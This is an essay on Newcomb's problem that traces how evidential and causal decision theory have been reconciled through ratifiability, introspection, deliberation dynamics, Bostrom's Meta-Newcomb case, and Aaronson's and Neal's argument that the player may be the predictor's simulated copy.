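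Consider a predictor that forecasts the player's final decision with 90% accuracy. If she supposes that she has decided on one box, she is 90% confident that it is full, whichever boxes she then takes. Taking only that box is worth $900,000, and switching to both at the last moment is worth $901,000, so one-boxing is not ratifiable. If she supposes that she has decided on both, the chance of a full box is 10%. Taking both is then worth $101,000 and switching to one is worth $100,000, so two-boxing is ratifiable. Jeffrey's rule therefore gives the causal theorist's answer.

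The calculation assumes that the decision is separate from the act and that the forecast follows only the decision. The result changes if the predictor also foresees van Fraassen's slips, and is 90% accurate about which boxes the player actually takes, whatever she has decided. A player who has decided on both boxes should then see a slip into one-boxing as a sign that the opaque box is full. Given that decision, one box is worth $900,000 to her and both are worth $101,000. One-boxing is now ratifiable and two-boxing is not.

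Van Fraassen's example was a prisoner's dilemma in which whatever stops one prisoner from carrying out a decision tends to stop the other too. Jeffrey had endorsed ratifiability in 1981, but this example persuaded him by 1983 that the rule does not always work. Sobel thinks the example is far-fetched, since strokes and truth drugs seldom affect two prisoners at once. But he thinks this doesn't matter, because a rule of rational choice should give the right answer even in far-fetched cases.

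Skyrms (1990) made the idea precise in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*. An act A is ratifiable if and only if U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A) for every alternative B, where U(B | A) is the causal expected utility of B, calculated with the probabilities the player would have if she learned that she was going to do A. To apply the definition, the player must first judge which states of the world her acts cannot influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid such causal judgements.

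Skyrms also considers a player who knows that she will maximise causal expected utility. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so she must be certain from the outset that she will take both boxes. One-boxing then has probability zero for her, so EDT cannot assign it an expected utility and cannot conflict with CDT. But her certainty depends on knowing that she follows the causal rule, so her example gives an evidential reasoner no reason to take both boxes.

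### How accurate the introspection must be

Eells's player knows her own state exactly. A formula shows what happens when she knows it only roughly.

Suppose that everybody has either a one-boxing trait or a two-boxing trait, that the forecast always equals the trait, and that 90% of people with each trait choose accordingly. Before choosing, the player gives odds of *o* to 1 that she has the one-boxing trait. A confidence of 0.9, for example, means odds of 9 to 1. People with the one-boxing trait are nine times as likely to take one box as people without it. By Bayes's rule, supposing that she takes one box multiplies her odds by nine, and supposing that she takes both divides them by nine. So:

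- chance of a full box if she takes one: *a* = 9*o* / (9*o* + 1)
- chance of a full box if she takes both: *b* = *o* / (*o* + 9)
- gap: *a* − *b* = 80*o* / ((9*o* + 1)(*o* + 9))

| Confidence in the one-boxing trait | Odds | Gap | Value of one box | Value of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.80 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 0.49 | $987,805 | $501,000 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 0.08 | $998,879 | $917,667 |
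| 0.999 | 999 | 0.009 | $999,889 | $992,071 |
| 0.9999 | 9,999 | 0.0009 | $999,989 | $1,000,101 |

EDT recommends two-boxing once the player's odds on her own trait reach about 8,880 to 1, or roughly 99.989% confidence. If she is 99% sure of her trait, the advantage of one-boxing has shrunk by nine-tenths but is still about $81,000. A 2009 LessWrong argument relied on faint introspection, which is far too weak to change the recommendation. The formula is symmetrical, so a player who thinks she has the two-boxing trait must be just as sure of it before EDT recommends two-boxing.

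CDT recommends both boxes in every row, since it makes no use of the gap.

If the player starts at even odds and 90% of people with the one-boxing trait have a certain feeling, that feeling can produce odds of 8,880 to 1 only if no more than about one in 9,900 people without the trait have it. Several weaker signs could together produce similar odds. Four signs, each ten times as common among people with the trait, would give odds of 10,000 to 1, but only if they were independent of one another given the trait. Four feelings that all came from the same cheerful mood would not be independent, so the odds they gave together would be closer to those from a single sign.

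The better the trait predicts the choice, the surer the player must be of their own trait before EDT recommends taking both boxes. If 60% of people choose in line with their trait, odds of about 830 to 1 on having a particular trait are enough. If 99% do, the player needs odds of about 98,900 to 1.

The derivation also applies to evidence from outside the player. Suppose an assistant who has seen the forecast gives her an unreliable hint about it, and let *o* be her odds, after the hint, that the box is full. The formula is the same, and even if the hint leaves her 99% sure that the box is full, there is still a gap of 0.08.

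Besides the fixed 90% rate, the formula assumes that the feeling or hint is linked to the choice only through the trait or the forecast. A player who has had the feeling must still be 90% likely to act in line with her trait, whichever trait she has. The smoking example didn't meet this condition, because the craving itself led people to smoke. There, knowing about the craving closed the gap completely, even though the woman was only 90% sure about the gene. So the player needs to know, with near-certainty, either the state that the predictor reads or the intermediate state through which that state affects her choice. Knowing only a symptom of either is much less useful.

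The 90% rate could also stop holding if players chose according to the table. Evidential reasoners who were 99.99% sure that they had the one-boxing trait would all take both boxes, and most of them would be acting against their trait. A player who expected this of people like herself could not keep using the 90% figure.

### Players who don't know their own minds

David Lewis thought that the tickle defence succeeds for a fully rational player who knows herself, but that this is not enough, because a partly rational player also needs to know what to do. As Huttegger quotes him, such a player may be moved by something other than her beliefs and desires, or may be unable to tell how strong they are before she acts. According to the figures above, almost everybody is in this position.

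Huttegger replies that it is fair to compare the two theories at their best, and that CDT is also demanding, because a player has to identify and weigh the relevant causal relationships. This is reasonable in general, but Newcomb's problem specifies those relationships. A player who follows CDT will take both boxes however little she knows about herself, while ignorance of her own mind can change an evidential theorist's answer.

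Ahmed, citing Horwich, suggested that nobody can apply a decision rule without knowing her own beliefs and desires. Schwarz thinks this is confused. The rule to maximise expected utility requires an agent's act to be the best one given her actual beliefs and desires. She can meet it without knowing what they are, much as a cyclist can keep her balance without knowing any mechanics.

Ahmed also suggested that deliberation would supply the missing knowledge. As the woman in the smoking case makes up her mind to smoke, she becomes confident that she will, and so discovers that she wants to. Schwarz objects that if she is already certain that she will smoke, the expected value of abstaining is undefined, and if she is only fairly confident, smoking would still be bad news.

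A third argument from Ahmed is meant to require less self-knowledge. Suppose the woman knows that smoking is worse news than abstaining, and that if she abstains it will be for that reason. Then abstaining would show only that she reasons as EDT recommends. It would not be evidence about her genes, so smoking would not be worse news, which contradicts the assumption.

Schwarz looked for a case to which this argument doesn't apply. He imagines a gene that causes a desire so strong that carriers would rather smoke and get cancer than avoid both. Everybody else has at most a mild wish to smoke. The woman's wish is mild, but she doesn't know that. Since all carriers smoke, abstaining would be excellent evidence that she isn't one, and given her actual desires, EDT recommends abstaining. But she doesn't know whether she has the gene, so she doesn't know that smoking is bad news by her own standards,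 and Ahmed's argument requires her to know this.

Schwarz is not completely sure that this story is coherent. The woman could hardly do the calculation herself, because she would have to notice that she dreads cancer more than she wants a cigarette. She would then know that she lacks the gene and could smoke without worrying. The example works only for someone who does what EDT recommends without seeing why. Such people surely exist, so the example is a fair objection to EDT as a standard for judging choices, but a weaker one to EDT as a method that people consciously follow.

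### When the predictor reads the end of the deliberation

A player can know her first inclination perfectly and still not know what the predictor forecast. If the predictor worked out what she would choose after an hour's thought, her inclination in the first minute is only a hint about the forecast.

Schwarz describes an experiment with roughly this structure. A woman has just swallowed a pill that prevents her from forming memories for a few minutes. The experimenter tells her that she faced the same boxes yesterday, after taking the same pill, and that he has filled the opaque box only if she took one box then. The transparent box holds $10, the opaque one holds $1,000 or nothing, and the money goes to her favourite charity. With these smaller prizes, EDT recommends one box as long as the gap is above 0.01. If people repeat yesterday's choice 90% of the time, the formula applies with *o*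 as her odds that she took one box yesterday, and EDT switches to two boxes only when those odds exceed about 880 to 1. She is unlikely to reach odds that high from a leaning she notices on entering the room.

Eells and Jeffrey could answer that she should keep thinking, since she will know the relevant state by the end of today's deliberation. Skyrms had already found a difficulty with this answer in 1982, and Huttegger sets it out in detail. Let *x* be the player's current probability that she will take both boxes. She raises *x* when taking both has the higher evidential value and lowers it when taking one does. Skyrms followed Eells and Jeffrey in assuming that the difference between these two values shrinks to zero as she becomes certain of either choice.

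Suppose, for example, that the gap is 3.2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.8 when she is equally likely to take one box or both. Taking one box then looks far better, so she moves towards it. As she becomes surer, the gap shrinks, and when she is about 99.97% sure of taking one box, it falls to 0.001 and the options tie. If she became any surer, taking both would look better and she would move back. She therefore stays at about 99.97% without becoming certain. A player ends up certain of taking both only if she starts out more than 99.97% sure of doing so.

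Eells responded in 1984 with a model in which the player also feels some urgency to decide, which leads her to avoid indecision late in her deliberation. Huttegger objects that how much a person dislikes indecision is not part of EDT, so Eells had in effect proposed a new theory. It is also unclear why urgency should push her towards taking two boxes rather than one.

In Huttegger's own solution, the gap keeps shrinking as long as the player is learning about herself, however undecided she remains. A tie between the options then gives her no reason to stop thinking. If each round of reflection halves the gap, ten rounds take it from 0.8 to below 0.001. She leans towards one box in the early rounds but eventually becomes certain of taking both. Huttegger shows that a wide range of models with these features end the same way.

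This answers Skyrms only if reflection keeps uncovering whatever links the choice to the forecast, and Huttegger acknowledges that it may not. If the predictor knows things about how the player decides that she cannot find out by thinking, the gap may stop shrinking at, say, 0.05, and one-boxing would then still be worth $49,000 more. Huttegger describes such a player as lacking integrity, meaning that she believes something besides her beliefs, desires and decision rule affects what she does, though that belief may be accurate. Nozick's being, with its apparatus and its theory of the player, is the sort of predictor that would know more about her than she does.

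Another view is that deliberation is itself a slow form of introspection. Wolfgang Spohn has argued that a player who first considers the question after the boxes are filled merely uncovers a view she already held. Neal rejects this because people can reconsider an opinion and reach quite a different one. His condition that private knowledge must not change the player's estimate of the predictor's accuracy rules out the tickle in any case.

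Outside Newcomb's problem, closing the gap may not be enough to make the two theories agree. Sobel gives the example of a man in a cinema who would love some popcorn but is nearly sure that the stall has sold out. He believes that the word "popcorn" flashes on the screen, too fast for him to notice, if and only if the stall has some. He is also almost certain that he will go to the stall only if the signal influences him. Going would therefore be strong evidence that there is popcorn. Let finding popcorn be worth 10, a wasted trip −10, missing available popcorn −1, and staying put when there is none 0. If he is 99% sure that there is none, the causal value of going is −9.8 and that of staying is −0.01. Under EDT, going is worth nearly 10 and staying about 0.

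When the man notices that he is inclined to go, he becomes confident that there is popcorn. He may become so confident that going would give him no further evidence of it, but EDT still recommends the trip. He might realize that his inclination came from a calculation and not from the screen, but Sobel's story requires him to draw no conclusion from this.

Skyrms proves more generally that no coherent model of deliberation in which the conditional probabilities change continuously can make the two theories agree in every decision problem. In his example, a "nice demon" always predicts the player's act correctly and prepares a reward only for that act, worth 1 for one act and 2 for the other. The evidential values remain 1 and 2 throughout. But once the player has settled on the act worth 1, the causal value of switching is zero, because the demon has not prepared the other reward.

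Neither example rescues the one-boxer. In Newcomb's problem taking both boxes is dominant, so a gap of zero is enough for agreement.

### What a deliberating player may treat as evidence

Some philosophers have tried to reconcile EDT with taking both boxes without appealing to introspection. They start from Frank Ramsey's remark in the 1920s that any present volition of ours is "(for us) irrelevant to any past event", although it may be a sign of the past to other people, or to ourselves later. If this is right, a player who is still deciding cannot treat her choice as evidence about a box that the predictor has already filled. As Schwarz points out, EDT then recommends both boxes even if she knows nothing about her own inclinations.

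In the 1980s, Huw Price made a point about screening off similar to Eells's. According to Schwarz, he later argued that a player who believes the contents of the box depend evidentially on her choice must also believe that they depend on it causally. Both theories therefore recommend one box if she accepts the dependence and two if she denies it. On this view, the usual story requires her to accept one kind of dependence while denying the other, which no deliberating agent can do.

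Ahmed is hard to place among the defenders of EDT. He uses the tickle defence to explain why EDT does not forbid smoking, but he thinks the greater wealth of one-boxers is a strong argument for taking one box in the standard Newcomb problem. The only Newcomb problems he accepts as realistic are versions of the prisoner's dilemma. In these, EDT recommends cooperating and CDT recommends betrayal, and neither answer is obviously wrong. Schwarz reports that Ahmed wants decision-makers to see themselves as part of the natural world. A player who does so can treat her own choice, like anyone else's, as a sign of whatever caused it.

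Ahmed's outlook seems more natural on the question of evidence. Suppose the player has watched 1,000 people deliberate freely, and the predictor was right about 900 of them, with the same success rate for each choice. Once she has taken one box, she will be 90% confident that it is full, and she can foresee this while deciding. Ramsey's remark implies that she should set that figure aside until she has acted. A causal theorist also sets it aside, but has a better explanation for doing so. The theorist accepts that the choice is evidence but denies that this kind of evidence is a reason for choosing.

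*Heart of DARCness* (Liu and Price, 2019) traces an older dispute about whether a player can have a probability for an act she is still considering. It defends a limited version of the view that she can't, because deliberation crowds out prediction. Levi, who had complained about the predictor's accuracy figure, held this view, and he rejected EDT and Joyce's version of CDT because both allow the player such probabilities. The objection is more serious for EDT, which uses the probability that the box is full given one-boxing. That probability is a ratio whose denominator is the probability of one-boxing, so it can't be calculated without that number. The causal calculation needs only a probability that the box is full.

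Joyce agreed that CDT can manage without probabilities for acts, but saw no harm in having them. He argued that a player who regards herself as free need not match her beliefs about what she will do to the evidence she had beforehand, because her decision itself gives her new evidence. In his view, she can therefore face a real choice in Newcomb's problem despite the strong correlation between people's choices and the predictor's forecasts.

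According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sobel also objected to the whole project on the grounds that even when EDT gives the right recommendation, it does so for the wrong reason. A player persuaded by Eells takes both boxes because she knows her own mind well enough, and she would have to take only one if she knew it slightly less well. The causal theorist takes both because the predictor has already filled the boxes, which is true even if the player has no self-knowledge.

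## 2001 to 2006: predictors that wait for the choice or simulate the player

Eells and Jeffrey wanted EDT to agree with CDT that the player should take both boxes. In the early 2000s, several writers instead made CDT agree with EDT that the player should take one box, by proposing ways for the choice to affect the money through ordinary causation.

Nozick had stipulated that there is no causal route from the player's choice to the contents of the box. Price and Liu (2018), in *“Click!” Bait for Causalists*, point out that if declining the $1,000 really causes the million to be in the box, causal and evidential theorists agree about what to do. They think this is a problem for causal decision theory, because a player might properly judge that the causal facts are not what the story suggests. Their discussion draws on work about causes that act backwards in time, whereas Nick Bostrom and Scott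 Aaronson found causal routes that run forwards.

### A predictor that may still be waiting

Bostrom's *The Meta-Newcomb Problem* (2001) describes a player who does not know whether the predictor has moved yet. In about half of cases like hers, the predictor predicts the choice and decides whether to fill the opaque box beforehand. Otherwise it waits to see what she takes, and puts the million in the opaque box only if she took that box alone.

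Suppose she knows nothing more. If the predictor is waiting for her choice, one-boxing gets her $1,000,000 and two-boxing gets her $1,000, so one-boxing is better by $999,000. If the predictor has already moved, one-boxing is worse by $1,000. At even odds, one-boxing is ahead by $499,000 under CDT. CDT recommends one box once the chance that the predictor is waiting exceeds 1 in 1,000, the threshold given earlier for any arrangement in which her choice may settle the contents.

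Bostrom then adds a Metapredictor, which has an excellent record of forecasting both the player's choices and the predictor's. It tells the player that either she will take both boxes and the predictor will choose after she does, or she will take one box and the predictor has already chosen.

An evidential reasoner can easily choose in this case. If she takes both boxes, the predictor will see her do it and leave the opaque one empty, so she gets $1,000. If she takes only the opaque box, the predictor has already made its forecast, and at 90% accuracy her expected payoff is $900,000.

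In Bostrom's version of the problem, a causal reasoner can never settle on a decision. If she expects to take both boxes, she has reason to think that the predictor is waiting for her choice. Her choice will then determine the contents, so she ought to take one. But if she expects to take one, she should think that the predictor has already moved, so she ought to take both.

Her deliberation could settle without producing a decision. If she is certain that the Metapredictor is right, the chance that the predictor is waiting equals her own probability of taking both boxes. One-boxing looks better to her while that probability is above 0.001, and two-boxing looks better below it. If she kept adjusting her probability, she would end up 99.9% sure of taking one box, and the two options would look equally good. Skyrms found that an evidential reasoner settles in much the same way, at about 99.97%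 in the earlier example.

The circle also arises only if the player trusts the Metapredictor to more than 99.9%. Suppose it is right 99% of the time whichever choice she makes. Even if she is sure that she will take one box, she then thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor is still waiting. One-boxing is better by 0.01 × $999,000 − 0.99 × $1,000 = $9,000, and further reflection does not change this, so CDT has a stable answer. An "excellent track record" could easily fall short of 99.9%, so Meta-Newcomb counts against CDT only if the player has a degree of certainty that few players could have.

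### The copy inside the predictor

Bostrom's player gets a causal route to the money because the predictor may act late. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2005), in *Dude, it’s like you read my mind*, found one for a predictor that always acts early. He had previously thought that the problem contradicted itself. His argument runs as follows:

1. A player can base her choice on anything she likes. In Aaronson's example, she remembers a counsellor at summer camp who found her hidden candy bars, counts the letters in five words from the memory, gets an odd number, and takes one box.
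2. A predictor that is reliably right about her choice must therefore be able to predict everything else about her. Aaronson calls the task "you-complete", a joke on the term for the hardest problems in a class in computer science.
3. To manage this, the predictor has to run a simulation so detailed that it amounts to a second copy of her.
4. The copy has the same thoughts as the original, so a player who is wondering what to do cannot tell which of the two she is. Pinching herself won't help, because the copy does that too.
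5. If she is the copy, the predictor is about to fill or not fill the real box according to what she decides.

So she should take one box. The forecast still comes before the real player's choice, and nothing has to travel back in time.

The economist Robin Hanson commented on the post that this was an ordinary case of time-inconsistency, because a player is better off being a one-boxer just before the predictor collects its last data but better off taking both boxes once she stands before them. Aaronson replied that the problem is odd because those two moments are meant to be identical. On his account, for all the player can tell, her deliberation in front of the boxes is the data that the predictor is collecting.

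Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, gives the same argument. He had written a paper about it about twenty years earlier, but the philosophy journal *Mind* rejected it. He credits Aaronson and a blogger called Count Iblis with having the idea independently.

Neal also uses the argument against a well-known defence of two-boxing. Nozick had asked the player to imagine a friend who can see into both boxes. The friend would want her to take both whatever he saw, so she should follow the advice she knows he would give. Neal answers that if the player is a simulation, the friend may not be there. If he is there and understands the situation, he will tell her to take only one.

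In 1979, David Lewis called simulation the best possible way of predicting a choice and suggested an atom-for-atom duplicate of the player. As Neal remarks in his 2026 paper, it is strange that Lewis and others described such a duplicate without noticing that the player might be the duplicate.

### How little suspicion is enough

In the argument, a player who follows CDT considers two situations. In both, the player wants the real player to end up with as much money as possible.

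| | She is the real player | She is the copy |
|---|---|---|
| If she takes one box | She leaves the visible $1,000 behind | The predictor fills the real box |
| If she takes both | She also gets the visible $1,000 | The predictor leaves the real box empty |
| Effect of one-boxing on the real player's winnings | −$1,000 | +$1,000,000 |

Let *c* be the chance that she is the copy. CDT recommends taking one box when $1,000,000 × *c* is greater than $1,000 × (1 − *c*), that is, when *c* is greater than 1 in 1,001. The threshold is slightly lower than for a waiting predictor because the copy gives up no real $1,000 by taking one box.

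When there is one real player and one copy, and neither can tell which it is, Neal sets *c* at a half. Under CDT, one-boxing is then better by $499,500, however accurate the predictor is. Under EDT, it is better by $999,000 × *R*, or $989,010 at 99% accuracy. The figures differ because CDT includes only the effects of this one decision, whereas EDT also includes the evidence that the other instance of the player has probably done the same. If both instances take one box, each decision contributes $499,500, for a total of $999,000.

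Neal assumes that the player knows how the predictor works, and sets aside the player who merely suspects a simulation. But the threshold is so low that even a slight suspicion can lead CDT to recommend one-boxing. Suppose the player thinks there is a 1% chance that the predictor simulates people, and a 50% chance that she is the copy if it does. On the simplest reckoning, she has a 0.5% chance of being the copy. One-boxing then gains her an expected 0.005 × $1,000,000 = $5,000 and costs her an expected 0.995 × $1,000 = $995, so CDT recommends it. The two choices break even if she thinks the chance of a simulation is about 0.2%.

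Someone who knows that the predictor is a simulator might also worry that the whole scene is a simulation, with no real player and no prize. Neal ignores this possibility, which is harmless here because both choices are worth nothing if there is no money, so the comparison depends only on the remaining possibilities.

Cheating raises the same issue. An anonymous reader of Aaronson's post thought a perfect record was evidence of a stage magician who changes the boxes after the choice, because that is a simpler explanation than a complete simulation of a human being. A causal reasoner who thinks the chance of such a trick is more than 1 in 1,000 should take one box.

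A long unbroken record alone can make the player that suspicious. Suppose she starts with one chance in a million that the predictor is a cheat who never fails, and otherwise believes that it is honest and right 90% of the time. Such an honest predictor would get 100 forecasts in a row right about once in 38,000 attempts. After seeing such a run, she should put the chance of cheating at about 3.6%. If she had taken the honest predictor to be right 99% of the time, the same run would less than triple her suspicion, leaving it far below the threshold.

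The familiar claim that CDT recommends taking both boxes "however accurate the predictor is" applies to a player with almost no doubt about how the predictor works. In the usual story, the predictor has a spectacular record, and the player must be more than 99.9% sure that no trick or copy of her lies behind it. A causal theorist can correctly reply that the story stipulates this, but a real person who met such a predictor could not rely on that stipulation.

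### One copy or several

Neal's 2006 paper also considers a predictor that runs several simulations, because each is unreliable, and goes by the majority. This gives the player a reason to choose at random.

With a single copy, she gains nothing by randomising. If she and her copy each take one box with probability *p*, her expected winnings are $1,000,000 × *p* + $1,000 × (1 − *p*), which is highest when *p* is 1. Aaronson had derived the same formula for a predictor that works out *p* and then fills the box with that probability. He concluded that flipping a coin doesn't change the paradox.

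Suppose the predictor instead runs three copies and fills the box if at least two of them take one box. The chance of a full box is 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. The real player's expected winnings are $1,000,000 times that chance, plus $1,000 × (1 − *p*). Neal finds that the expected winnings are highest when *p* is about 0.99983.

Each instance should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times. The real player then has a 1 in 6,000 chance of collecting the extra $1,000, which is worth about 17 cents. She loses the million only if two copies take both boxes in the same game, a risk that costs her about 8 cents. On average, she comes out about 8 cents ahead of the player who always takes one box.

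A gain of 8 cents is too small to matter in practice. Neal calculates it because some arguments for one-boxing treat the real player and her simulations as a single person who must always choose alike. If that were right, the player and her simulations could never gain by choosing differently from one another.

The player inside the game can reach the same value of *p*. She has one chance in four of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. She has three chances in four of being a copy, but then her choice matters only if the other two copies disagree. The expected advantage of one-boxing is therefore:

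−¼ × $1,000 + ¾ × 2*p*(1 − *p*) × $1,000,000

This is zero at Neal's value. If *p* were any higher, she would prefer to take both boxes, and if it were a little lower, she would prefer to take one, so she has no reason to move away from that value.

The expression is zero at one other point, where *p* is about 0.00017. Below that, each instance is so sure the others will take both boxes that she sees almost no chance of casting the deciding vote. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, which makes her surer still. A causal reasoner who begins more than 99.983% confident of two-boxing therefore keeps two-boxing and wins $1,000, although anyone choosing *p* for all four instances together would avoid this. This cannot happen with a single copy, because that copy's choice always determines the contents.

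### Predicting without a copy

Most of the objections to Aaronson's post concern the step from accurate prediction to simulation. A reader, Wolfgang, pointed out that the predictor has to forecast just one choice, so it may need to model only a small part of the brain. Aaronson replied that the player could make that choice depend on any memory or feeling she liked. He also said he was defining a complete emulation of a person as anything that can predict her behaviour.

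The player has reason to wonder whether she is the copy only if the predictor contains something with experiences like hers, and defining every successful predictor as a copy doesn't guarantee that it does. A parent can be nearly certain that a child will choose ice cream over turnips without reproducing the child's thoughts. Another reader, Cheshire Cat, doubted that people can base a decision on just any aspect of their experience. Even if they can, most players probably won't.

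Wolfgang added that Aaronson's solution would weaken if it became famous, because the predictor would only have to check whether a player knew and accepted the argument. If everybody did, the predictor could fill every box without simulating anyone, and two-boxing would then be the best choice.

In *PHYS771 Lecture 18*, a student raised a similar objection to Aaronson's version of the argument, saying that a limited set of data would predict people very well most of the time. Aaronson agreed. He had once written a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next, and it was right about 70% of the time because people are bad at typing randomly. He could not beat it himself, although he knew exactly how it worked. One student, who said he "just used his free will", held it to 50%.

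If a program of that kind could predict choices between boxes with 70% accuracy for each choice, EDT would recommend taking one box. No player could suspect that she was living inside the program, so CDT would still recommend taking both. The simulation argument therefore does not resolve the original conflict between EDT and CDT for crude predictors.

Neal accepts this for moderately accurate predictors, and in 2026 he describes one that uses ordinary statistics. But he argues that to be right 99.99% of the time, a predictor must simulate the player's thoughts, along with the room in which she has them. Some players waver, and their choice may depend on whether a certain memory comes to mind or a pencil breaks during a calculation. Statistics about other people cannot capture such details, because nobody else has quite the same brain. In 2006 he had said it was up to his opponents to suggest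 how anyone could make such accurate forecasts without simulation or backward causation.

This is persuasive if the predictor has to accept every player. A predictor that could pick its players might invite only people with long-settled opinions and predict their choices very accurately by reading what they had published. But many of those players would know what they had published, so they could work out the forecast if they learned the method. The gap would then close, as it did for the philosophers whose predictor based its forecasts on their profession.

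A predictor that makes mistakes may still be simulating the player. Neal imagines a nearly perfect simulation followed by a careless assistant who fills some boxes wrongly. If the assistant errs 10% of the time, the predictor is right only about 90% of the time, but a copy that takes one box still raises the chance of a full box from 10% to 90%. If the player has an even chance of being the copy, CDT favors one-boxing by $399,500. Against an equally accurate predictor that uses only statistics, CDT favors two-boxing by $1,000.

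Whether a simulating predictor could exist depends on physics and neuroscience. Quantum mechanics forbids copying an unknown quantum state without disturbing it, which rules out a perfect duplicate of a person. But a good enough duplicate might need only coarser facts about the brain, such as the strengths of the connections between its cells. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) calls it an unsolved scientific question whether physics sets interesting limits on scanning, copying and predicting a brain. Neal guesses that a conscious simulation quite similar to the player is possible in principle, but that for some players it would often choose differently from them.

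Neal also assumes that a detailed enough simulation of a person is conscious. A player who is certain that it isn't can be certain that she is the real player, and Neal thinks she should then treat the simulation like any other statistical predictor. But she has to be almost certain, because if she thinks there is even a 1% chance that simulations are conscious, the earlier calculation applies and CDT recommends taking one box.

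### What the copy wants

So far we have assumed that the simulated player wants the real player to be rich, but it is not obvious why she would. The simulated player will never spend the money, and the predictor will probably switch her off once she has chosen. In the comments on Aaronson's *Quantum Computing Since Democritus Lecture 18*, one reader asked what the simulated player would find on opening the box. Another suggested that the predictor would have no reason to run the simulation that long.

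The argument fails if the copy cares about nothing outside the simulation. The player should then choose as though she were real, since her choice doesn't matter to her if she is a copy. CDT again recommends taking both boxes, and EDT still recommends taking one.

Neal finds such indifference bizarre in a copy who has all the real player's thoughts and is never sure that she isn't the real player. He even doubts that it is coherent, since people change from minute to minute and someone who cared only about "me" in this narrow sense would have no reason to care about her own future. This goes too far. A person may care about her future self precisely because she will become that self, whereas the copy shares the real player's past up to the scan but will never become her.

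The argument requires the copy to care only a little about the real player. Suppose the copy values each dollar the real player gets at a fraction *w* of what the real player would. At even odds, one-boxing gains $1,000,000 × *w* and costs $1,000, so CDT recommends it as long as *w* is greater than 0.001. Most people care more than that about a sibling. In 2006, Neal also offered a way to avoid the issue by supposing that the player had always meant to give the winnings to charity. The copy and the real player then want the same charity to get the money.

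If a simulated copy of the player values her own survival and will cease to exist once she chooses, she may prefer to keep deliberating for as long as the predictor lets her. The usual version of the problem rules this out by having the player care only about the money.

### What the copy is told

Telling the player that she is real does not defeat the argument. The copy has to face the same situation as the real player, or the copy's choice would be a poor basis for the forecast. So if the predictor tells one of them that she is real, it must tell the other too. Since the player would hear this whether or not she was real, hearing it gives her no evidence that she is.

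Only something that the simulation left out could help the player tell that she is not the copy. For example, a trusted friend might come in unexpectedly after the predictor has filled the boxes. If she started from even odds, CDT would recommend both boxes only if such a sign was at least 1,000 times more likely to reach the real player than the copy. If her copy had seen no such sign and had taken one box, she would leave with $1,001,000 by taking both, and the predictor would have been wrong about her.

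The same reasoning leads to the complaint that Omega lies. In the standard story, Omega is completely trustworthy and tells the player that it has already made its prediction. This statement is false when the copy hears it, because Omega is still waiting to see what she does. The simulation works only if she believes the statement, and she believes it because Omega is supposed to always tell the truth.

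Omega could avoid lying by telling both the simulation and the real player, "Either you are my simulation, or I have already made my prediction." This is true whoever hears it. But the player can then infer that her choice may determine what goes into the box, so if she cares about the real player's winnings, CDT recommends taking one box, as EDT does.

The complaint therefore gives some reason not to call this a Newcomb problem, since the player is supposed to know that the contents are settled. Neal allows two responses. One is that a player who may be a simulation is not in a Newcomb problem, in which case Neal thinks no Newcomb problem with a nearly perfect predictor is possible. The other is that this is a genuine Newcomb problem and the right answer is to take one box. The complaint does not apply to a predictor that estimates the player's reaction without creating anyone who could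 be deceived, but such a predictor gives the player no reason to think she might be a copy.

Transparent boxes require a more elaborate deception, because to find out what the player would do on seeing the million, the predictor has to show her copy a million dollars that nobody has yet put in the real box. A player who sees the money therefore can't be sure that it is there. If she is real, taking only that box costs her $1,000. If she is the copy, doing so gains the real player at least $999,000. If the two are equally likely, CDT recommends leaving the $1,000 behind, as FDT does, even though she appears to see the million.

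## 2009: the argument that any concrete predictor removes the paradox

Aaronson and Neal each worked out what a player should do against one kind of predictor. *Formalizing Newcomb's* (cousin_it, 2009), posted to LessWrong on 5 April, tries to cover all the workable kinds by describing four versions of Omega. The player should obviously take one box against two of them, and the other two, according to the post, leave no coherent problem to solve. In the comments, cousin_it concluded that "given any concrete implementation of Omega, the paradox utterly disappears."

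Mackie had made a similar survey in 1977 and reached a similar conclusion. The 2009 list added the simulating predictor and a stronger argument against predictors that read the player's mind. Mackie had said that some players might fool such a predictor, but cousin_it argued that no such predictor could exist.

### Five kinds of Omega

Paul Crowley, another LessWrong user, soon added a fifth version, and cousin_it then gave all five names.

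| Omega | How it gets its forecast | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal | It reads the choice from the future through a time loop | Take one box |
| Simulator | It runs the player's decision procedure | Take one box |
| Terminating | It scans her brain and calculates the answer, without running a copy of her | Impossible |
| Singleton | It does the same, but the universe has room for only one such device | Nobody can model it, so there is nothing to discuss |
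| Cheating | It puts the money in after she has chosen | Take one box |

If the predictor uses a time loop or cheats, the player's choice causes the contents of the box, so EDT and CDT agree. They also agree if the predictor simulates the player, provided that the player may be the simulated copy and cares what the real player wins. Nozick had ruled out influence on the past, so a predictor that uses a time loop was not part of his problem.

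Crowley thought that anyone who actually met a being like Omega would conclude that it was cheating, and should therefore take one box whenever its method was unknown. A later LessWrong thread, *Is Omega Impossible?*, took the same view and suggested a stage magician's trick, as did the reader of Aaronson's post. Crowley also proposed a sixth Omega, which makes its best guess and then enforces it with mind-control lasers from orbit, much as Mackie's hypnotist controls the player's choice.

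The commenter brianm objected that a realistic player would not know which type of Omega she faced. cousin_it replied that she should then assign probabilities to the possible types, with a large weight on time loops and simulators because a workable scanner is harder to imagine, and that she would therefore take one box. CDT recommends one box given those weights, because a chance of about 1 in 1,000 that the choice affects the money is enough. But a player who is nearly certain that Omega uses an ordinary forecasting method would give time loops and simulators almost no weight, so this reply gives her no reason to take one box.

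The philosopher Toby Ord suggested a stranger mechanism. Omega uses a quantum coin to decide whether to fill the box, then destroys the world if the player's choice doesn't match the result. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, every outcome of the coin happens in some branch of reality, but people survive only in the branches where Omega was right, so they would see a perfect record. Ord noted that the right choice depends on how often Omega fills the box. If Omega fills it half the time, both choices are equally dangerous and the player should take one box. If Omega fills it one time in 100, one-boxing would destroy 99% of the branches and two-boxing only 1%.

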